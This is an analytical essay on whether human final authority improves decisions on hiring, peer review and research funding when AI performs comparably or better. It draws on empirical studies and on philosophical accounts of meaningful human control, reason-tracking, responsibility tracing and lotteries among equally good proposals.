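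Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, repeats the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The results vary enormously between experiments, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the same pattern appeared with a newer technology and an almost completely new set of studies.

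An institution could easily misread the larger number. A funder that sees its panel's judgements improve with an AI tool may conclude that people and AI make a good team, when the tool might have done better alone. Experimenters often don't test the AI alone either, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons include that measurement.

The combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding is exploratory. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a large field experiment that divided the work in this way. A recruitment company in the Philippines received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. It randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and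 decided whether to make an offer.

The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. In fact 9.73% of the applicants it interviewed received an offer, against 8.70% of those interviewed by a person. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be there a month later. A revised version by Jabarian and Henkel adds that the people hired were no less productive. The authors suggest that many human interviewers, each working slightly differently, add noise to the information that recruiters use, and that a consistent interviewer reduces it. It did not go smoothly for everyone, since 5% of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI and another 7% had technical problems. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) also notes that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. (After the study,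 Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company.)

This experiment gives some support to human authority, because recruiters made the final decisions and outcomes improved. But no applicant was assessed by an AI that both conducted the interview and made the final decision, so it is unknown whether the recruiters' judgement helped or hurt. When an AI had done the interviewing, recruiters gave less weight to interview scores and more to the language test.

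### AI reviews and the best human reviews

Research papers are very different from data-entry jobs, but it has recently become much harder to defend peer review by saying that judging research needs an expert. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI with reviewers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that comments on academics' drafts before they go to a journal. It pays its reviewers well and asks them to read the whole paper. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high in quality, and former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

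The comparison covered all 124 eligible papers submitted from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no other tools, and once with instructions written for it and access to the web. GPT-5.5, a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, then judged the AI reviews against the human ones.

The AI review won every pair. According to Inside Higher Ed, it also rated higher on average in all seven areas the judge scored, which ranged from theory and methods to figures and tables. King and Worthington found no invented sources in the AI reviews, and the share of claims that were incorrect was about a third of that in the human reviews. Three former editors of major journals ranked 10 pairs picked at random and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

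An AI judge may be biased when comparing human and AI reviews. King and Worthington acknowledge that AI models can prefer text written by other AI models and can overrate reviews that are fluent but generic. They tried to address the first problem by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and the second by checking each review's claims against the paper. They report that the AI reviews did better in every analysis.

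In *The Machine Starts*, the political scientist Musgrave objects that the judges did not have the papers in front of them, so they may have rewarded the form of a review more than its scholarship. The AI judge did make the overall ranking from the reviews alone, but the check on claims used the papers. He also says that nothing in the design separated form from substance, but this overlooks the rewritten reviews. His better point is that the judges worked from rapidPeer's criteria, which ask for comprehensive comments. An AI model should be good at producing these because it processes the last table as thoroughly as the first page.

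The editors' rankings are stronger evidence than the AI judge's, because editors do not share its biases, but there were only three editors. If each ranked all 10 pairs, 87% is 26 of 30 rankings, and these are not independent because they concern the same 10 papers. The result makes it unlikely that editors generally prefer the human reviews, but it does not show how large the AI's advantage is or whether it holds in every field.

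King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026, one favoring human reviewers and one favoring AI. Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*. Zancanaro and colleagues asked two editors to rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing who had written the reviews. The editors scored three AI models above the human reviewers on five of seven criteria. The first study compared the points raised and the second compared editors' ratings, so both results could easily be true.

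The most careful human assessment is probably *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours scoring 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. Carnegie Mellon University, which has built a reviewing tool on this research, reports that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The finding about incorrect criticisms conflicts with King and Worthington's, perhaps because they used a newer model, or because specialists catch mistakes that an AI checker misses. Either way, journals can now get very good comments on manuscripts from AI.

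### Good reviews and correct decisions

RapidPeer's reviewers comment on manuscripts to help authors revise them. RapidPeer tells reviewers not to concentrate on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a particular standard, so King and Worthington had no accept-or-reject decisions to check. They also did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

An excellent review can still be of little help to an editor deciding whether to accept a paper. It might make ten accurate criticisms that the author could fix in an afternoon, whereas a three-line review that identifies a fatal flaw gives the editor enough to decide. Musgrave argues that the best human reviewers find the few points that matter most and help the editor judge where the field should go.

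AI has done less well in tests of the decisions themselves. Shen et al. (2026) tested several open-source models as peer reviewers and concluded that they were too inaccurate to decide alone, though they might help with initial sorting. These models were weaker than the best available, so the result may not last. Any such test also requires someone to say what the correct decision was, and researchers have often used the decision the journal or conference actually made. CMU calls this a shallow measure, and it would penalize an AI for rightly disagreeing with a bad rejection.

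King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop using human reviewers routinely. The editor would still decide, based on the paper, an AI review and the author's reply to it, and would call in a human reviewer only when necessary. So the research that looks most damaging to human authority threatens the reviewers' advisory role more than the editor's authority to decide.

### Whether there is a right answer

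The main reply to the objection is that an override can make a decision less accurate only if an accurate decision was possible. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) give this reply a useful form in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*. They took ten criteria from the guidelines of 13 conferences and journals and asked whether reviewers can establish the truth about each one when they decide.

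| Truth at the time of decision | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Relatively reliable | Complete reporting |
| Limited | Technical correctness, adequate methods, coverage of the literature, reproducibility, ethics |
| Unavailable | Novelty, significance, fit with the venue, clarity |

Only one criterion out of ten is in the top row, and the criteria that usually decide between competent papers are in the bottom one. Wang and colleagues argue that a better model cannot fix this, since it still has only reviewers' past opinions to learn from. (They conclude that institutions should limit the influence of any single unchecked judgement, whoever makes it.)

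The phrase "at the time of decision" makes the argument look stronger than it is. The test in Hoffman and colleagues' study predicted how long recruits would stay, although no employer knows this on the day of hiring. Predictions are needed only when the truth is not yet available. The argument should depend on whether the institution will later see an outcome that it accepts as a measure of what it wanted.

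Later outcomes mostly won't show whether evaluators judged the significance of research correctly. Citations arrive within a few years, but they measure attention, which a famous university or a large grant attracts by itself. A funder also never finds out what the proposals it rejected would have achieved. Dawes noticed a similar problem in admissions, where officers feel vindicated when the students they chose do well, even though a good programme helps anyone who gets in.

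The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* reports that the makers of an AI tool used it to score the originality and validity of 57,455 biology papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. The scores of nearly 3,000 papers correlated positively with the rank of the journals that later published them, and the makers consulted experts where score and rank disagreed sharply. This shows that the tool agrees fairly well with editors and scientists, so it is useful for quickly guessing what they would say. It doesn't show that the tool is more accurate than they are, because the makers had no later outcome to test the scores against.

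Dawes admitted that a department cannot measure the long-run professional success it hopes for in a student, but he argued that it may still know which facts point towards success, such as grades, test scores and letters of recommendation. Adding these up could be better than combining them by intuition. He also described studies in which a formula that imitated a judge did better than the judge. In one of them, students predicted other students' first-year grades from ten facts about each person. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, while formulas built to copy their predictions reached 0.50. A common explanation is that the formula applies the judge's general policy without the judge's inconsistency.

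If that happened in peer review, the "la Caixa" models, which learned only to imitate reviewers' scores, could be better than the reviewers they copied. This is a real possibility, but Dawes could see the improvement only because the students eventually got grades. A funder without any such outcome to check against can tell only that the models are more consistent than the reviewers.

### Choosing, checking and predicting

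How much the reply protects human authority depends on the task. It works best for the final choice made by the funder's panel. Suppose two sound proposals are competing for the tenth grant, one for a cheaper malaria test and the other for a theory of how proteins fold. Neither may be better, even though they are not exactly equal, a possibility that philosophers take seriously. If so, the panel makes no mistake when it funds one and the algorithm prefers the other. It would still be unfair for the panel to choose for a bad reason, such as friendship with the applicant, whatever the algorithm's ranking.

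The reply fails when the question is whether a paper contains an error. In 2008 researchers hid methodological mistakes, such as faulty random assignment of patients, in papers on clinical trials and sent the papers to 607 reviewers, who found 27% of the mistakes. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave the same papers to 15 language models. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors, and the worst found more than half. The models are unlikely to have relied on memory of the old papers, because detection reached 99% in a further test on 58 trials published in 2026.

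The computer scientist Nihar Shah called the comparison with people a little unfair, because a language model does not stop looking for mistakes. The reviewers in 2008 were not told to list every mistake, and many may have stopped after finding a good enough reason to reject the paper. This is a fair criticism of the 27% figure, but it only weakly supports human checking, since real reviewers stop early too.

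An editor who dismisses a correct report of faulty randomisation has made a mistake, however important she thinks the paper is. Checking such reports is still sensible, because AI tools also flag problems that do not exist, as Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* notes. The article also cites a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, in which 35% said a Google tool had found errors in their manuscripts. But whether the randomisation was faulty is a question of fact, and the editor's final authority does not make her more likely to answer it correctly.

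These results also change where some criteria belong in the table. Wang and colleagues put technical correctness and methods in the middle row partly because the outcome depends on how carefully a reviewer reads and how much she knows. A machine that reads every line can move those criteria towards the top. Novelty might also move up a little, since it depends partly on whether anyone has done the work before, and a model can search far more literature than a person can. Significance and fit will stay where they are.

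Predicting job performance falls somewhere in between. Huq suggested that job performance might be impossible to measure, but a company can count the calls an employee handles or check whether she is still there after six months. If managers' exceptions to an algorithm's recommendations keep turning out badly by such measures, the managers can't defend them by saying there is no measurable target. A university appointing a professor is in a different position. It could count her papers and grant income, as many universities do, but these measures leave out much of what it hoped for.

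### One model for every institution

All of this evidence concerns individual decisions. An institution might improve each of its own decisions by using the best available model and still harm research or employment as a whole if every other institution uses the same model. In the assessment by 45 scientists, AI reviews of the same paper varied less than human ones. The criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers.

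When funders all use the same model, a good proposal can be more likely to be rejected by every one of them. Say a good proposal has a 30% chance of being mistakenly rejected by any one funder, and its author tries three. If the funders judge independently, the chance that all three reject it is about 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). If they all use one model that gives the same answer each time, the chance is 30%. Each funder is as accurate as before, so none of them would notice the problem in its own records.

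Real human panels are not independent. Reviewers in a field read the same journals, often trained in the same departments, and may all dislike the same kind of work. Some of their disagreement is carelessness, the noise that made the AI interviewer in the Philippines look good. But even careless disagreement gives a rejected applicant some reason to try again elsewhere.

King and Worthington themselves warn that AI reviews could push papers towards the same arguments and conclusions, citing research in which AI favoured conventional and majority ideas. King has also asked, "Should OpenAI and Anthropic be deciding what's good science?" Musgrave describes a related fear that whoever writes the reviewing instructions will fix in place the views that happened to dominate the discipline when AI reviewing began. It would probably help if journals used different models and wrote their own instructions,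 but the overlap between AI reviewers suggests that matching the variety of human reviewers would be hard.

Human final authority protects against this only if people see the work that the model scores poorly. If several funders used the same shortlisting software, differences in taste between their panels would not help a low-scoring proposal, because no panel would read it.

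## Control as responsiveness to the right reasons

The imaginary funder's panel never sees most of the proposals. Whether the funder still controls its grants depends on what control is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven approach this through an older philosophical question about how much control a person needs over an action to be responsible for it.

### Guidance control

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, such as genes or upbringing. Those who think responsibility requires a special human power to escape such causes may have to say that responsibility is lost whenever someone hands a decision to a machine. Sceptics about free will say that nobody is ever responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if causes fully explain it.

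In 1998 the compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described the kind of control that responsibility requires, which they named guidance control. Its two conditions both concern the "mechanism" that produces an action, such as a person's ordinary deliberation.

1. The mechanism responds to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, it would recognise the reason and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances.
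2. The mechanism is the agent's own. She sees that her choices affect the world, sees that others may fairly react to her because of this, and has good evidence for both beliefs.

Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and agree that she ought to go out, but still be unable to, so she fails the first condition. A brainwashed man may respond to reasons, but he fails the second condition because the reasons are somebody else's.

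Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat software and the people around it as one mechanism, which must meet a version of both conditions to be under meaningful human control. The first becomes tracking, which requires a decision-making system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate people from the result. The second becomes tracing, which requires at least one person to understand the system and their own responsibility for it.

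### What it takes to track a reason

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Imagine a tennis fan who sees Federer about to win the Wimbledon final, makes a coffee, comes back to see him serving for the match and turns off the television. In fact rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. Federer then won this year's match too. The fan's belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she did not know he had won, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost. Nozick's view is that knowledge has to follow the facts, so that a different fact would have led to a different belief. (The absent laptop owner who assumes his screen is blue fails for the same reason.)

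Tracking also means ignoring what does not matter. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare it to a mercury thermometer, which responds to temperature but not to humidity.

High accuracy does not prove that a system is tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and seemed to do it perfectly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was relying on the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

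A system under meaningful human control has to respond to both the facts and people's reasons. If an applicant's circumstances change, the funder's process should register the change. If the funder decides that repeating old experiments is as valuable as running new ones, the shortlist should change too. No system does this every time, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

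The system includes much more than the software. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) include the car, the driver, the traffic lights and the traffic laws in a driving system. The funder's system similarly includes the panel, the application form, the eligibility rules, the cutoff at 20 and the deadlines. Any of these can make the funder's decisions more or less responsive to reasons.

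### Changing one fact at a time

The funder should presumably respond to whether the idea is sound, whether the answer would matter, whether the team could do the work and whether the application is honest. It should ignore the polish of the English and any friendship with a panel member. Some reasons are harder to classify, such as the applicant's university, since a famous one may have better equipment. A simple way to test for tracking is to change one fact about a proposal, keep the rest the same, and check whether the outcome changes as it should.

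Suppose the software ranks an applicant 15th. If she had taken two years of parental leave and published four fewer papers as a result, her idea and ability would be the same, so her rank should be too. But if the software awards points for papers published in the last five years, she might drop to 60th. Every panel member may know how to allow for a career break, but that doesn't help her because none of them will see her proposal. The funder could fix this without anyone reading more proposals by asking about leave on the form and extending the five-year window by the length of the leave.

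Two tests can show whether a proposal's rank depends on its method's reliability or its popularity. The proposal should keep its rank if the method becomes less popular but stays just as reliable, and it should fall if the method becomes less reliable but stays popular. A model trained on past scores, like those at "la Caixa", may fail both tests. Popular methods are often reliable, so a model could predict reviewers' scores quite well while responding only to popularity, as the classifier responded to snow. Checking it against more past scores would not expose the fault if the reviewers had made the same mistake.

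Finally, suppose the applicant invented her pilot data. The funder should then reject the proposal instead of funding it, and probably investigate. But the text may be the same whether the data are real or not, and neither software nor a panel can respond to the difference if it reads only the text. The funder can respond only if it has another way to learn the facts, such as a request for the raw data or a procedure for whistle-blowers. If a colleague reports the fraud a week after the awards, the funder's response also depends on whether its rules let it withdraw a grant.

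These tests are harder to interpret in a competition, because a proposal might improve enough to climb from 300th to 90th and still rightly be rejected. An auditor therefore needs to look at how far proposals move in the ranking, as well as at who wins. Testing the panel, unlike testing the software, would also require busy experts to read invented proposals.

### Control without approving every case

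The extended counting period for parental leave is a small example of control without intervention. People write the rule once, and it responds to every applicant's leave without anyone having to notice it. By contrast, a director who approves all 400 of the software's decisions individually but sees only the scores cannot respond to anything the scores leave out. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make this point about a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on an AI's recommendations, without the ability to use that authority.

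Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defend the same view against critics of autonomous weapons who want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They agree with Roorda, who defends such weapons, that commanders can be in control by planning carefully beforehand. But they fault him for assuming that existing planning procedures will be good enough, since commanders may not understand what new weapons can do. An institution could make the same mistake by relying on its approved procedure without checking whether it works.

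A system can also follow its user's commands without tracking the user's reasons. In 2016 a man died when his Tesla, on its "autopilot" setting, hit a lorry. The car would have braked if he had touched the brake pedal, so in one sense he controlled it. But he wanted both to let the car steer and to arrive alive, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that the car was not designed to detect when these aims conflicted. It could, for instance, have slowed down and stopped when he ignored its warnings. They conclude that a more automated car could be under better human control.

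Control does not guarantee good decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because she wants the military advantage. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control and that she is to blame. Similarly, a funder that bought software to favour its founder's old university would have control of the software and be to blame. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons, since the founder's loyalty is not a good reason for a funding decision. The account therefore needs to specify whose reasons count.

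### Whose reasons count

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons on a "proximity scale", according to how closely they influence what the system does. For example, a driver steers right to leave the motorway, leaves the motorway to get home, and wants to be home early to do well at work the next day. The nearest reasons are simple and usually immediate. Plans are further away, and a society's laws and values are further still. The scale also helps identify who shares control of the system, because drivers typically supply the near reasons and governments the distant ones.

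They suggest that a self-driving car could follow the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In their example, Lucy feels like driving, so the car gives her the wheel. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over again, because her wish to drive now conflicts with safety.

At the funder, a programme officer's wish to finish the shortlist by Friday would give way to the policy on career breaks, which seems right. But the more distant reason is not always the better one. A panel member may want to keep a brilliant proposal that runs slightly over the page limit, but the limit is the more distant reason. She could reply that she is serving a still more distant value, the progress of science. That may be true, but people would have to argue about what this value requires, because the scale does not determine the answer. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio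 accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

According to Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), the intentions and plans on this scale are not strictly reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, while a motivating reason is whatever moved the person to do it. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but not a normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track normative reasons, because guidance control was always about these. A drug addict has motivating reasons for what she does, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons to stop.

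Software trained to imitate reviewers' scores tracks, at best, the reviewers' motivating reasons. To track normative reasons, it would have to give different scores wherever the reviewers were wrong.

A system that tracks only good reasons can also be overbearing. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse. A funder faces a milder version of this problem when a researcher abandons a promising line of work for a question that might damage her career. The funder should not mark the proposal down just because it thinks her choice unwise.

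Veluwenkamp also finds a problem with using tracking to decide who is responsible. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that a reason for one person is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances. If so, no set of reasons belongs to the operator and not to the designer, and knowing which reasons a system tracks does not reveal who controls it. Supporters of the account could reject those moral theories, or go back to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to decide who is responsible. This suits the funder well, because invented data give the programmer, the panel and the chief executive the same reason to stop a grant, and who should answer for the failure is a separate question.

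Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose limiting where a system may be used according to what it ought to do as well as what it can do. Carmakers already define an "operational design domain", the roads and conditions in which automated driving can work, and a person has to drive outside it. The proposal adds a moral boundary to this domain. One of their examples is software that scores recorded job interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer may hope to reduce discrimination and consider more applicants, while applicants want some control over how they present themselves. The designers would have to consult both sides, settle the boundary and state it openly.

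A funder might draw the boundary so that software checks eligibility and shortlists ordinary projects in fields with many past proposals, while people assess applications involving career breaks or unusual combinations of disciplines. Setting such a boundary is probably the most practical of the three proposals for an institution, since applicants could read the boundary in advance and object to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that it will always be blurred. They want people to decide when to depart from it, and to be free to judge a task unsuitable for AI altogether.

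### A phrase with several purposes

These refinements have not produced agreement, and Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition. "Human" could refer to the designer, the operator, the person judged or the government, and "control" could be over the training data, the inputs or the results. The phrase could even mean human-like control, in which case a machine that responded well to moral reasons might qualify with no person involved. Tracking alone does not rule this out, which is one reason the account also needs tracing.

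The phrase "meaningful human control" is vague, which makes it easy to endorse because each reader can interpret it in their own way. In the medical literature, the review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health* found 59 passages that endorsed it as a guiding principle, 6 that criticised it, and 103 that took no position.

In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Davidovic (2023) thinks the main problem is that people call for human control without saying what it is for. She identifies five purposes and argues that each needs a different institutional design. Depending on the purpose, the funder would put people in quite different places in its process.

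| Purpose | Where the funder would need people |
|---|---|
| Safety and accuracy | Wherever tests show that they improve the results, which might be nowhere |
| Responsibility | In a clearly identified post |
| Morality and dignity | At the final decision on each applicant |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Among the applicants, who must understand the process well enough to challenge it |
| Institutional stability | Wherever they are visible, even if they change nothing |

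The last row reflects Davidovic's observation that an institution sometimes wants only the appearance of control, because it helps people trust the institution. She leaves open whether this is a good reason, but rejected applicants who found out would be entitled to feel deceived.

Her list also shows the limits of tracking. A system that responds to the right reasons should make fewer mistakes, so tracking serves accuracy well, but it does much less for dignity. The funder's process could respond correctly to every fact about an applicant without any person considering what the decision means for her, and Susienka thinks people are owed that consideration in grave cases.

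### When reasons do not rank the options

The proximity scale, the restriction to normative reasons and the moral boundary all help select the reasons a system should consider. Kozlovski argues that even the right reasons often fail to identify one best option, and that the theory of meaningful human control has no way to deal with this.

He assumes that a choice is rational because of how the reasons for each option compare by some standard. Saying that sushi is better than pizza means little without a standard such as taste or health. A rational person takes the option that is better by the chosen standard, or picks at random if two are exactly equal. Reasons underdetermination occurs when neither option is better and they are not equal.

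The philosopher Joseph Raz calls such options incommensurate, and he thinks people face them most of the time. His example is a choice between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. For someone with talent for both, neither may be better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. A standard test is to improve one option slightly. If the two careers were equal, an extra £100 a year in law should decide the choice, but for most people it would not.

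People can still compare many things that have no common unit. Kozlovski notes that justice has no unit of measurement, yet an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is plainly less just than one with fair and unbiased quotas. A panel can likewise tell that a careless proposal is worse than a careful one. The difficult comparisons are between proposals that are good in different ways, such as the malaria test and the theory of protein folding competing for the funder's tenth grant.

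A numerical ranking has to put one of them first. Say the software marks importance and originality out of 10, and gives the malaria test 9 and 5 and the protein theory 5 and 9. If importance has a weight of *w* and originality has the rest, the totals are:

- malaria test: 9*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 4*w*
- protein theory: 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 4*w*

The malaria test ranks higher whenever *w* is above 0.5. With a weight of 0.55 it scores 7.2 and the protein theory scores 6.8, and with a weight of 0.45 the scores are reversed. If nothing about science or the funder's mission favours 0.55 over 0.45, the reasons do not support ranking either proposal above the other. Giving marks of 9 and 5 already assumed that importance and originality can be measured in comparable units. The reasons do support part of the ranking, because a proposal with 4 for importance and 4 for originality would rank below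 both under any weighting.

Kozlovski applies this objection to all three attempts to specify which reasons count. Normative reasons can leave a choice open, as in the example of the two careers. A moral boundary excludes some reasons, but those that remain may still conflict. The proximity scale could settle every choice if it assigned each reason a number, but that would mean inventing a unit of measurement where none may exist. He compares this to calculating the perfect response to a mutiny by unpaid soldiers, when an officer could reasonably either negotiate with them or punish them.

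The last criticism is a little unfair, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the relative position of reasons on their scale matters. They order reasons by time and complexity, which does not require a unit of moral importance. But it is unclear why a reason's distance from the action should decide whether it takes priority. The criticism is more damaging to ordinary scoring software, which adds up numbers.

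Underdetermination also makes explanations less useful. Kozlovski imagines an AI meal planner that chooses a banana over a pear because the banana is creamy. The user asks whether creaminess is better than the pear's sweetness, and the planner answers that it isn't, but that creaminess is a good thing about bananas. This baffles the user, because the pear had a good thing about it too. Similarly, if a funder tells the protein researcher that it chose the malaria test "because it could save lives", the reason is true but doesn't explain why her proposal lost.

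Kozlovski calls underdetermination widespread, but he also says that researchers still need to establish this with real cases. Disagreement among reviewers would not be enough to show it, because some reviewers may be careless or poorly informed. Underdetermination may well be common near a cutoff, where a panel has already dismissed the weak proposals and funded the outstanding ones. In such cases tracking can require the funder to choose from the proposals that the reasons allow and to avoid bad reasons for choosing, but it cannot require a particular winner.

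### Making a commitment

Philosophers who attribute these cases to vagueness often recommend choosing a more precise standard. If it is unclear which of two men is balder, one can decide to count hairs. The funder could defend the weight of 0.55 in the same way, by saying that it has decided to favour importance slightly and that another funder could reasonably do the opposite. Kozlovski's objection would then be much weaker, because the ranking would express an open policy. The objection still applies when the weight is hidden in a model, or when the funder presents the result as a measurement.

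The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that two options can be related in a fourth way besides better, worse and equal. They can be "on a par", comparable overall but valuable in different ways. A person can then create a new reason to choose one option by committing to it. Someone torn between medicine and philosophy might decide to be the kind of person who takes responsibility for others' well-being, which gives her a new reason to choose medicine. She could instead "drift", choosing an option without endorsing anything in particular about it.

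Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that AI advice cannot make this commitment for the decision-maker. The argument already assumes an AI that draws correct conclusions from all the relevant data, so better technology would not help. A conversation with a language model might prompt her to think of a new reason, or she might find one in its text and make it her own. But if she just does what it recommends, she has not committed to anything. Someone who only wants to choose without committing can use the recommendation as a coin toss.

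Villiger argues, in part, that language models produce text and not reasons, because they do not think. Many people would dispute this, but the conclusion does not depend on it, because a wise friend, who certainly has reasons, could not make the commitment either.

A more practical worry is that AI will mistake hard choices for easy ones. Someone who commits to tennis over football behaves exactly like someone who preferred tennis all along, so data about her behaviour cannot distinguish the two. The same problem arises for a model trained on a funder's past decisions. If earlier panels committed to malaria research when they could equally well have backed protein folding, the model may learn that malaria proposals are better. A new panel would then see higher scores for malaria proposals, and might not realise that the scores reflect earlier panels' choices and that it is free to choose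 differently.

Villiger suggests programming AI to flag possible cases of parity, for example where the values at stake differ in kind and neither option dominates. The funder could similarly run its ranking under many different weights and tell the panel which proposals always rank ahead and which change places.

It is less clear that a committee can commit in Chang's sense. Her examples concern people shaping their own lives, whereas a panel decides about other people and often spends public money. A funder could decide to be the kind of organisation that funds research on neglected diseases. But it should announce this before researchers apply, since a commitment first made in the panel meeting is hard to distinguish from favouritism.

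### A lottery among the finalists

If the reasons do not favour either proposal, the funder could draw lots. Drawing from all 400 proposals would ignore good reasons to reject many of them. Drawing 10 winners from the 20 finalists is better, but still wrong if some finalists are clearly stronger. Suppose the panel agrees that 6 are outstanding and 4 are weaker, but cannot rank the other 10. It could fund the 6, reject the 4, and draw lots for the remaining 4 grants, which would give each of the 10 a 40% chance.

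A lottery is a reasonable way to drift even though these proposals are not exactly equal, and it ignores no reason that could have settled the matter. The standard view of rational choice, by contrast, allows picking at random only between exactly equal options. The panel would still be answerable for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin has chosen a random method and cannot blame the coin.

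A lottery has some advantages over a human choice. Friendship cannot influence the draw, and the funder can truthfully tell unsuccessful applicants that their proposals were good enough but unlucky. A researcher who loses one funder's draw also has a fresh chance in another funder's draw, which she would not have if both funders used the same model to break ties.

If the panel drew lots, it would lose the chance to shape its programme. Four independent draws might produce four malaria projects, and a sensible panel could prefer a mixture. That preference is a reason in its own right, so the panel should act on it first, perhaps by drawing one winner from each field. People would also still have to judge which proposals belong among the 10, and the proposal just outside the group may be almost as good as those in it.

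For ordinary grants, then, a lottery among proposals the panel cannot rank seems about as good as a human choice, and better than choosing by tiny differences in score. But a lottery would be a poor way for a university department to appoint a professor, because her colleagues will have to work with her for years and it matters that they chose to.

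## Who is responsible when a committee accepts a machine's recommendation

Tracing, the second condition for meaningful human control, concerns what somebody has to know before a result can count as theirs. A panel that follows a software ranking often knows much less about its method than a panel that draws lots, which knows exactly what method it used and can describe it to the people who lost.

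### One person who knows enough

The idea of tracing is older than AI. A drunk driver may be in no state to control the car when it crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to cases involving several people and a machine. They require that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may fairly blame them for those effects.

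The same person has to understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that nobody then satisfies the condition. The funder could easily end up in the same position. The supplier's engineers might know that their model handles unusual combinations of disciplines badly and expect the panel to correct for this. The panel might take responsibility for the awards but assume that the shortlist is sound.

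The funder would need to do more than name someone in a policy. Kozlovski points out that the responsible person needs suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility. Tracing is also meant to prevent harm, since people who know they will have to answer for a system have a reason to check it.

If nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, there is a responsibility gap. According to *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, the debate about such gaps assumes that neither designers nor users have enough knowledge or control to be responsible for what some systems do, and that the systems cannot be responsible themselves. But organisations produced similar gaps long before they had AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, note that bureaucracies and companies already suffer from the "problem of many hands", in which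 so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. A committee is a small example, because each member may assume another has checked the software.

### Herbert and April

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) offers a useful test case in two versions. In the first, Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects a job applicant called April because she is a Black woman. He is clearly to blame. In the second, Herbert's company has bought a decision support system, and he rejects April because the system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but a trustworthy body has accredited it and Herbert reasonably believes it is fair. He still has final authority over the decision.

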